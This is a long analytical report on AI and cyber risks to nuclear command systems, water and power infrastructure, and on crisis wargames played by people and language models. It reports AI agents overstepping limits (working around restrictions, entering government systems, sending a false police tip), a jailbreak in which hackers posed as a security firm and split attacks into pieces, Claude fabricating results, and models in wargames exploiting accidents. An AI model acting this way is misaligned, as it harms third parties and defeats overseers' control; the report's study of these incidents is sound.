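Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case that October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

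In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were closed to the public, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the service handles health statistics. Chinese officials who found an American model in one of their own ministries' systems would probably have been slower to accept that it was an accident.

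These cases make an unauthorised cross-border incident plausible because each part has now happened. Agents have gone beyond their tasks, entered government systems and reached another country, and one went undetected for two months. Such late detection is a problem for the planned US-Chinese incident channel, because a government can't report an accident it doesn't know about.

These cases differ greatly from an accident in nuclear command. Claude and the OpenAI model reached systems connected to the internet, whereas a command network has far stronger barriers. An agent would be more likely to damage such a network by accident if an intelligence service had deliberately placed the agent nearby with orders to explore. A list of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen, because companies run very large numbers of agents and most runs go unreported. The public cases came from companies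 and a civilian institute that chose to disclose them, which a military cyber unit would be much less likely to do.

### From office networks to plants and command posts

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) says that once attackers reach a plant's controllers, the main barrier is their lack of knowledge of the industrial process. Public AI models may be acquiring that knowledge. The security company Kaspersky believes that industrial firms use these models to help solve engineering problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the information the models accumulate.

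The Frenos result also supports this, because models that had information about a target could often connect it to a harmful objective. Cooling Tower provides some evidence from a simulated process, but neither test included a physical plant. There is therefore strong evidence that AI can help an attacker reach industrial controllers, moderate evidence that it can help manipulate them, and weak evidence that it can cause lasting physical harm to a chosen target.

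Frenos, Forescout and AISI did not test anything that resembled NC3. A government that ran such a test would have strong reasons to keep the result secret, whether its defences held or failed. Outsiders therefore have to judge a command network's vulnerability by how much it has in common with the networks in the public tests.

The business computers of military contractors are the most similar to the systems used in these tests. They run ordinary software and connect to the internet, so the Zero Energy result applies to them fairly directly. Satellite ground stations and commercial communication links may be the next most similar. Old equipment and independent sensors protect the core of a command system, and its designs are secret, so a model can have learned little about them from public text. An attacker there would also face officers on watch, whereas AISI's ranges had no human defenders.

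The tests provide little evidence about NC3, but they could still affect strategic stability. As Acton argues, a state could think it was under attack merely because it believed in a rival's skill. Chinese planners can read that two American models broke into a hardened network in every completed run, but not how those models would perform against China's own command system, and they may have no test of their own that reassures them. If a warning link then failed for an ordinary reason, they would be more likely to suspect an American hacking agent than they would have been a year earlier.

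### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. In a speech for the NCSC's annual report in November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were now fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. So far, defenders of ordinary software may have gained at least as much as attackers, though Horne still expected the number of incidents to rise sharply.

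*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by AISI and the NCSC, also suggests using AI to detect intruders and automate the response. In a less encouraging test, reported by MSSP Alert, the security company Simbian gave several models records of real attacks and asked them to find the attackers and their tactics. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 46%, below the pass mark of 50%. Simbian concluded that defence is harder for AI than attack. However, the models it tested are now out of date, and an attacker's success in a range without defenders is not a fair comparison with their results.

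Industrial systems probably favour the attacker more than ordinary software does. Attackers and owners can both use AI to find flaws in a controller, but the owner may have no patch, or no safe time to install one. Automatic responses are also riskier in a plant, since a program that wrongly cuts off a controller could stop the pumps it was meant to protect. Owners can still use AI to find controllers that are needlessly reachable from the internet and to watch for unusual behaviour. Forescout advises them to have people check the results.

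The four to seven months before open-weight models catch up are much less useful to a water utility whose next planned shutdown is a year away than to a software company that can issue a patch in days.

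## Attacks on power, water and other services

The US government says hackers already use AI against industrial equipment outside the laboratory. On 19 August 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned of an "active threat" to programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by the German company Siemens. That summer hackers also disrupted American water systems and, reportedly, a British power plant. Both attacks did more harm than anything described in the August warning, but no public evidence links AI to either.

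### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes hackers who search for American controllers that are open to the internet and run old software or have weak protection. The hackers then use scripts that AI has generated from public information, and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and the program it runs.

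The agencies listed manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the main targets, but reported no damage. They judged that the hackers were probably studying plants, testing attacks on particular controller models and preparing to cause disruption later, so an owner could be a victim without noticing anything wrong. The agencies warned that hackers could also target arms manufacturers, which use the same controllers.

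They did not name a culprit. But a month earlier, federal agencies had said that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from Siemens and several other makers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

The agencies stated as fact that AI had generated the scripts, but did not explain how they knew. Investigators might have recognised the style of AI-written code, obtained an AI company's records or spied on the hackers. Style alone would be much weaker evidence than the other two. The agencies also gave no measurements to support their statement that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time such attacks require.

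### Water systems in at least a dozen states

On Monday 27 July 2026, an operator in Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, found that the water treatment plant's pump was not working. Crews took the plant offline, and the town asked residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. The crews restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

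Hackers had attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota that week. Officials in the town of Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency, and Clayton County, near Atlanta, told customers to boil their water after a pump station failed. The FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) gave a higher count that included possible intrusions. It reported no widespread disruption to water supplies or treatment. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall so many targets suffering physical effects at once.

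American intelligence agencies soon judged that Iran was likely responsible, several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February. The officials called the assessment preliminary and warned that the hackers might be posing as Iranians to raise tensions, although former intelligence officials thought this unlikely (Volz and Londoño, 2026, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*). Neither the Iranian government nor its best-known hacker groups claimed the attacks.

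President Trump rejected the idea that Iran was responsible and blamed Minnesota, whose leaders he called "grossly incompetent". Schneier (2026), in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems*, questioned this explanation because six other states had also been hacked.

By 12 August the government had not officially blamed anyone for the July attacks. CNBC later reported that CISA, the FBI and the EPA had blamed Iran, but it may have been referring to an earlier warning. In April, EPA (2026) and three other agencies had warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting equipment at some water plants, and they updated the warning days before the July attacks.

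The hackers appear to have chosen easy targets, such as devices that were open to the internet and still had their factory passwords. Breaking into such devices does not require AI. In 2023 an Iranian-linked group broke into a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made its equipment display anti-Israel messages. American agencies later counted at least 34 controllers in the country's water sector among the devices the group had compromised. A large number of victims is therefore not, by itself, a sign that hackers used AI. The hackers of July 2026 may have used AI-written scripts, since Siemens controllers are common in water plants, but the August advisory does not connect the two campaigns.

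### A small British power plant

The Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026. The British government confirmed that an incident had affected a small generator but did not accuse Iran or anyone else. Officials would not name the site or say how the attackers got in, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026).

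The plant was a "peaker", which runs when demand is high or the wind is low. A government source called it "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Many British peakers run for only a few hours a week. A plant that runs five hours a week would lose about three hours of generation over four idle days, so the length of the shutdown makes the attack sound more damaging than it was. It is unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant themselves or the owner switched it off while technicians investigated.

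The public evidence against Iran is thin. SecurityWeek (2026) noted that other newspapers based their accounts largely on the Telegraph's. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said he had "medium confidence" that the same group had attacked the British plant and the American water systems. He also said that nobody outside the investigation knew which devices the hackers had reached, which makes the two attacks hard to compare. There is no public evidence that the hackers used AI.

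*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) quotes James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who thought four days might be quite a quick recovery. He was more concerned about whether the attackers could have moved from the plant into other parts of the grid. The government said there had been no risk to the wider energy system but published no technical findings.

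### Volt Typhoon and China's counter-charges

The American government's most serious accusation against China concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has not yet disrupted anything. Microsoft named and first described the group in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies said it had broken into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Some of the organisations were on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases.

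The agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to reach operational technology (OT) and disrupt it in a crisis or war. They based this partly on the choice of targets, because a small water company has few secrets worth stealing. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server close to its industrial systems. They mostly used legitimate tools already on the victims' computers, so defenders had little malicious software to find.

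This is good evidence of long, hidden access and somewhat weaker evidence of its purpose, since spies need such access too. The agencies' argument about targets makes espionage a less likely explanation for the access to water companies. Guam also shows how an attack on civilian infrastructure could affect nuclear forces. Its power company supplies the American bases, which regularly host bombers, some able to carry nuclear weapons. A blackout there could look like the first step of an attack on those bombers.

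China denies the charge. In several reports published in 2024, its national computer virus centre attributed Volt Typhoon's activity to a criminal ransomware group and accused American agencies of inventing a Chinese campaign so that they could win larger budgets. Microsoft and the American agencies stood by their findings. The hackers kept their access for years without demanding a ransom, which fits poorly with the criminal explanation.

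Beijing makes similar accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of hacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, as well as energy, transport, water and communications networks in the surrounding province. A Chinese security expert involved in the inquiry said AI had apparently written some of the attack code. This appears to be one of the earliest such charges against a government. The investigators did not publish enough of the code for outsiders to judge whether AI wrote it.

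That October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. Telephone networks, banks and power grids rely on precise time signals to stay synchronised. The ministry said the hackers had first exploited a flaw in staff members' foreign-made phones in 2022, and later used 42 hacking tools. It also said they had tried to reach the centre's precision timing system so they could disrupt it later. Washington makes essentially the same accusation about Volt Typhoon.

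The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the charge. The American embassy in Beijing replied that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. Intelligence agencies usually refuse to comment on true and false charges alike, so the lack of a denial is not an admission. The accusation is plausible, since a time service would be a valuable target for any large intelligence agency, but the ministry did not release its evidence in a form that others could check.

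### The campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman responded that China opposes hacking and acts against it.

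The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and gave it the attack in small pieces that looked harmless. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the hackers still had to check its results.

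This was espionage, and Anthropic did not report that Claude had reached any controllers. Some security researchers complained that the company published no technical traces for other defenders to look for. Still, Anthropic's evidence that the hackers used AI is better than the evidence in the August advisory, because Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions and Claude's replies. It would have had no such records if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers. As open-weight models improve, state hackers who want to stay hidden have good reason to switch to them, and AI companies will probably detect a smaller share of such campaigns.

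According to Dragos, an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Claude to explore it. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that Claude identified a gateway to industrial equipment and a platform for managing it, then researched how to get access. A hacker stealing office data might once have overlooked that equipment or not known what it was.

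### What AI has changed so far

AI has mostly made old methods easier to use. Mueller told Sabin that hackers might once have had to buy an industrial device or study its manuals before attacking it, but a model can now do much of that reading for them. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that AI had shortened the time between when a flaw is published and when a working script to exploit it appears. People who could not have written such a script can now get one.

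Cheaper attacks could put rare equipment at risk. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security pointed out that the world might have only a dozen of a particular industrial system. Suppose an attack on that system takes $60,000 of expert time to develop. That is $5,000 for each of the twelve possible victims, which may be more than the attack is worth. If AI reduced the cost to $600, it would be $50 each.

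Wieczorek thought an attacker might now need only "$3 and three minutes". That estimate seems much too low for a new attack on a controller, given how much time and expert help Forescout needed just to adapt an existing one. It may be about right for getting an answer that a model can find in a manual.

Infrastructure owners leave controllers open to the internet, keep factory passwords and struggle to install patches. Hackers exploited these weaknesses long before language models existed. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, expects AI mainly to increase the number and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks". A utility could block many of these, whether or not they involve AI, by disconnecting its controllers from the internet.

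So far the damage has been limited. Hackers in 2026 stopped pumps, lowered water pressure and caused some flooding, and a small generator was out of service for four days. In December 2015, Russian hackers without generative AI cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Skilled hackers working for a government could therefore already do more harm than any publicly known AI-assisted attack on infrastructure has done since. AI may allow less skilled groups to do as much harm, but none is known to have done so yet.

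### New help for utilities

The July attacks encouraged American efforts to help small water companies. Project Franklin, a pilot programme that sends volunteer experts to rural utilities, had already begun. It brings together the hacking conference DEF CON, the National Rural Water Association and Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official. In August 2026 its organisers were launching the Water Watch Center to support utilities through the outside companies that already manage their security. They are also working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to defend OT in the water sector during attacks, with money from DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

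The speed of these agents would help small utilities, which rarely have anyone watching their networks at night, but the agents would carry the usual risk of automatic responses in a plant. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association uses a simpler defence, keeping internet technology out of the wastewater system he runs. He gives up some convenience but avoids the cost of securing that technology.

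These programmes are small relative to the problem. McLaughlin counts more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems in the United States. WaterISAC, which shares warnings about threats among utilities, has about 400 members, or fewer than three for every thousand systems. Some members presumably run several systems, but most small operators still lack this source of early warning.

Braun says volunteer programmes will need federal money to reach the whole country. Under President Biden the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The Trump administration has since cut the federal cybersecurity workforce. After the July attacks the American Water Works Association asked Congress for more money, and several senators introduced bills on water security.

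Other countries have also begun work. SoftBank and OpenAI launched a service in June 2026 to patch software in Japan's critical infrastructure. After the attack on the generator, the British government briefed the heads of energy companies. It was also updating its cybersecurity rules and planned a new energy resilience strategy. The size at which a plant must report an attack will matter, because the generator was well below the legal threshold.

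### Why the public record is incomplete

The British public heard about the generator weeks later, and only through a newspaper. Britain's NCSC was understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power station operators, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). A plant that small has no duty to report, so anyone who relied only on mandatory reports would have concluded that nothing had happened.

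The NCSC handles far more incidents than it makes public. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. Outsiders cannot check that percentage or tell how many incidents involved AI. In the United States, Lee said he knew of victims of the July campaign outside the water sector, but did not name them.

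Some victims do not know hackers attacked them. The crew in Braham first saw a broken pump, and might have recorded an ordinary fault if state officials had not told them about the other towns. In 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre made the opposite mistake, blaming Russian hackers for a failed water pump after finding a login from Russia. The login belonged to a contractor who had been on holiday there, and federal investigators found no evidence of an attack.

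After a large campaign of attacks, people are especially likely to link unrelated events. A data breach in late August 2026 at Micro-Comm, an American company that supplies water utilities, soon raised concerns about Iran-linked attacks. But the company said the FBI had described the breach as opportunistic and not aimed specifically at Micro-Comm, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US water sector hack raises concerns over Iran-linked cyberattacks*.

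Most experts who explain these attacks to journalists work for security companies. They often see evidence that nobody else has, but they also sell protection against the danger they describe. Anthropic's motives are mixed too, since its report that hackers had misused Claude embarrassed the company but also advertised how capable the model was. Governments have a similar conflict, because describing a hacking campaign in detail may reveal how an agency watches the hackers, but saying too little leaves utilities unprepared.

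Investigators can confirm an attack more easily than they can confirm that the attacker used AI. They can see that a pump has stopped, but a script does the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it. Counts of "AI attacks" will therefore miss many cases and may wrongly include some in which a person wrote code that resembles a model's. As more programmers use AI for ordinary work, investigators will also be able to infer less from its use about an attacker's identity or skill.

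### Whether rivals who accuse each other share a concern

The United States and China each accuse the other of secretly entering civilian systems in peacetime in order to disrupt them later, and both name energy, transport, water and communications among the targets. The similar accusations suggest that both governments see their infrastructure as vulnerable and fear an attack on it, though a government may also publicise a charge to embarrass its rival or gain leverage in negotiations.

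The American and Chinese governments fear the same kind of attack but want different solutions. Each wants the other to leave its networks, but neither admits that it has anything to withdraw. A joint investigation of Volt Typhoon would require China to hand over evidence against its own hackers, and a joint inquiry into the time service centre would require the United States to do the same.

The suspected Iranian attacks offer a better basis for cooperation. Siemens sells the same controllers in China, so a script written for an American water plant could work against a Chinese one. A third party could also try to make one power blame the other. American officials warned in July that the hackers might be posing as Iranians. The United States was already at war with Iran, so wrongly blaming Iran would probably have changed less than wrongly blaming China in peacetime.

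Governments' actions at home are also evidence of how worried they are. The United States issued urgent warnings about its water systems in the same year that state officials complained of deep cuts to federal cyber defence. Its president publicly dismissed his own intelligence agencies' explanation for the attacks. Many American officials clearly fear attacks on infrastructure, but this fear has not overcome disputes about money and party politics.

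Chinese officials may see American fear of such attacks as useful. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the Volt Typhoon intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning, although the Chinese officials did not explicitly say that their government was responsible. If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing regards access to American infrastructure as a way to discourage Washington from defending Taiwan, and would be reluctant to give it up merely because both countries fear such attacks.

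## What crisis games show about people and AI models

Researchers have no real case that shows how leaders would react to a hacked nuclear command network, so they use crisis games, in which people play a state's leaders in an invented emergency and decide what the state does. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, who runs such games, told the cybersecurity news site The Record that hers are like a National Security Council discussing a crisis around a table. Unlike a survey, a game can keep people in the crisis for hours and make them argue with colleagues. Players can also explain their decisions afterwards, a benefit that Panda and Reddie (2026) stress in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*.

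### A cyber weapon against enemy NC3

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied hacking in a nuclear crisis in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Over two years, 580 people played in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario. Nobody played the neighbour, so every team faced the same situation.

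The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some were in both positions, and some were in neither.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Planned to hack enemy NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
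|---|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable | 28% | Just over 30% (combined with the row below) | None |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (combined with the row above) | None |

The teams that planned a hack without having a cyber weapon had simply written one into their plans.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. That 9% is about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without the cyber weapon is more convincing, because every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon. If half the teams had it, the probability of this happening by chance was well under 1%.

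Players often saw hacking as less escalatory, partly because the neighbour might not trace it, but it tended to accompany overt attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's ability to use nuclear weapons. Of these, 39 planned to hack its NC3, and 19 of the 39 also planned to use other means, such as air strikes. The briefings described the cyber weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the vulnerability.

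A promise not to hack a rival's NC3 would therefore be hardest to keep in a severe crisis. Among teams that had the cyber weapon and were not vulnerable to the same attack, 45% used it in the first scenario and 82% in the second. Being vulnerable did not deter teams in the second scenario either, and some gave it as a reason to strike first with their own cyber weapon.

### How vulnerable teams reacted

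Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyber weapon, 60% said in the first scenario that the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48% said so in the second. Some doubted that their own missiles would launch. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

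This is evidence against the theory that a state would fire early because it feared losing command of its forces. But the players knew only that the neighbour could attack their NC3. They did not see sensors fail or detect an intruder, so the game did not test whether leaders would mistake a cyberattack for the start of a nuclear strike.

Some vulnerable teams reacted in another dangerous way, by delegating the power to launch or handing it to machines. The researchers quote from the plans but do not give a count, so it is unclear how common this was. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, an AI agent that disabled a command server by mistake could set off a nuclear strike that no president had chosen. The order would arguably still satisfy the promise that Biden and Xi made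 in Lima, because a person would decide to launch.

Another team planned to announce that all its nuclear sites could launch on their own if the country came under nuclear attack or lost the war. Such announcements are meant to deter a rival from hacking.

### Advisers who distrusted AI

With sponsorship from the US State Department, the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, ran an exercise about AI inside NC3. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie et al., 2023) describes how AI researchers and policy specialists played security advisers in a crisis among four invented countries. As the exercise went on, AI moved from individual systems to merging their data, then to advising decision-makers and finally to helping choose targets. Players also had to deal with rivals whose AI matched theirs and with attacks on the software that advised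 them.

The players trusted human sources more than AI. They worried about data poisoning, especially when a single system merged all the data, and feared that leaders would misjudge when to trust the system. Most had little objection to a program for reducing casualties, but one that assessed escalation risk was far more controversial. Some players would not rely on the AI during the crisis but left it running to see how well it performed.

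AI researchers and policy specialists also used the word "explainable" differently. The researchers meant technical methods that make a model's workings easier to inspect, whereas the policy specialists often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. Two governments that agreed to use only explainable AI in early warning could likewise mean different things by the word.

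The institute sorted possible confidence-building measures into four groups: promises to renounce or limit certain military uses of AI; shared standards for safe use; training and the exchange of good practice; and better crisis communications. It arranged them by the effort and collaboration they would need, which indicates how feasible they are but not how much danger each would remove.

The players thought that sharing methods for testing AI could make a rival's warning systems more reliable, and so reduce the risk of war for both sides, but that sharing too much could help the rival improve its weapons. They also wanted any AI in NC3 to give leaders more time to check for false alarms. China and Russia had largely avoided such discussions, so the list of measures mainly reflects American views. The players said both countries needed to join.

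The exercise is better evidence of what worries experts than of how AI changes their decisions because, as the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* notes, it was not specifically an experiment. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a randomised trial from early 2023 in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power whose level of AI varied from game to game. The AI level had no observable effect on their strategy. People may say a rival's AI worries them and still handle the crisis as they would have anyway, although players who have seen what newer AI can do might react more strongly.

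### Language models as leaders

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports that early American attempts to replace human players with computer programs led to more "rational" play but also more nuclear use. In the study's own game, human experts and language models faced the same crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

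The most detailed recent games are in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), for which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each game involved two invented nuclear powers, with one model leading each side. On each turn, each model announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

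At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because Payne's software sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents.

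No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line. After a rival used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, models de-escalated only 18% of the time. Schneider, who also worked on the 2024 study of invented countries, told Politico, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

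GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against other models rose from zero to 75%. In one game, it mostly held back for eighteen turns and then, just before the deadline, ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited". A simulated accident escalated them into all-out war. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and plot.

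The simulated accidents are the part of Payne's study that most resembles the danger of a stray AI agent. They occurred in 86% of games, and only the side that suffered one knew the move was unintended. Some models tried to exploit the confusion. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned after one accident that its rival might now think it unpredictable, and that this could be useful. A human government might be similarly tempted to let a rival believe that a damaging accident was a deliberate show of strength.

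### How much depends on the rules

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint therefore usually lost, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. The 95% figure shows that these models will use nuclear weapons in a contest that rewards it, but it is much weaker evidence that they would recommend nuclear use when asked to keep a country safe.

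*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test that supports this caution. AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. But when the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

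League and Dawson suspect that the goal mattered more than the model's character. Panda and Reddie instead blame the models' training text, because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Both explanations could be true. League and Dawson could not tell which difference had changed the result, because they ran each version only a few times and let players write their own moves, whereas Payne had players choose from a menu.

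*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single decisions instead of a game. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. In questions about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

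The models often contradicted themselves. The researchers asked each crisis question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it is not necessarily bias. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

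### Are models more warlike than people?

Nuclear weapons were used by 9% of human teams and in 95% of Payne's games, but the models had many more chances to use them. Each human team wrote only one plan for the severe scenario, while an average game between models lasted almost 16 turns and involved about 31 separate decisions. The two rates therefore don't show that AI is about ten times as dangerous. If each of 31 decisions had an independent 9% chance of leading to nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it. At 2% per decision, the figure would still be 47%.

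Human decisions are not independent in this way, because a cabinet that has rejected nuclear use once will probably reject it again. The calculation shows only that these two percentages cannot settle whether people and models are equally warlike. The Taiwan game is a fairer comparison because people and models played the same scenario. It supports the view that models can be more aggressive than people, but the models it used are now several generations old, and the game could not test nuclear use.

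The reluctance to concede may not be unique to machines either. Few of Schneider's human teams were willing to give up the disputed region, but they relied heavily on diplomacy and sanctions in the first scenario, and many wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. Unlike Payne's models, they also had colleagues to restrain them. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

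### Playing without real consequences

People may take risks in a game that they would avoid in office, because nobody dies if they decide badly. League and Dawson note that games also encourage players to act, since doing nothing for three hours is dull. A good reply is that all of Schneider's teams played under the same artificial conditions. Those conditions may have inflated the share of teams that hacked enemy NC3, but they do not easily explain why teams with a cyber weapon were more likely to use nuclear weapons than teams without one. A more common but weaker reply is that a good game can feel real. The strategist Thomas Schelling recalled players who came to treat the crisis as one that could really happen.

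If games make people bolder, the low rate of nuclear use is more reassuring. The finding that vulnerability did not lead to early nuclear use is harder to trust. In theory, vulnerability leads to early use because it frightens leaders, and fear is probably what games reproduce least well.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers made the cyber weapon unusually powerful. They admit that a real one could probably work this well only against a highly centralised command system with few backups. They suggest that states add more independent routes to their networks, so that potential attackers are less confident that a hack would work.

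### Mostly American players

About 71% of Schneider's players were American. The team ran sessions in the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina, but not in China or Russia. The results are therefore better evidence of how American officials might use a cyber weapon than of how Chinese leaders would respond to one.

This matters most for the finding on delegation. If the Chinese experts in the Carnegie dialogue were right that the United States has the advantage in hacking NC3, China's position looks most like that of the teams that were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon. Some of those teams loosened control over their weapons, but China's leaders, who keep launch authority highly centralised, might be less willing to do so. The two states in the game also had equal forces, unlike the United States and China. A joint game with Chinese and American players would be a modest confidence-building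 measure, and each side would learn how the other interprets an intrusion.

### Models as advisers

Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models are evidence about models, not about crises between human leaders. Payne largely agrees, and says that nobody proposes letting such models make nuclear decisions. He studies them because they may help to analyse intelligence or assess a rival's next move. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and worsen the blind spots in human judgment.

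An AI adviser's errors matter only if people act on them. In the 2023 exercise, players distrusted AI, but Wehsener and colleagues thought this distrust might fade as officials got used to AI. If it did, automation bias could become the greater problem. A better test would compare the decisions of human teams advised by a language model with those of teams without one. Jensen and colleagues recommend research on how people and models decide together.

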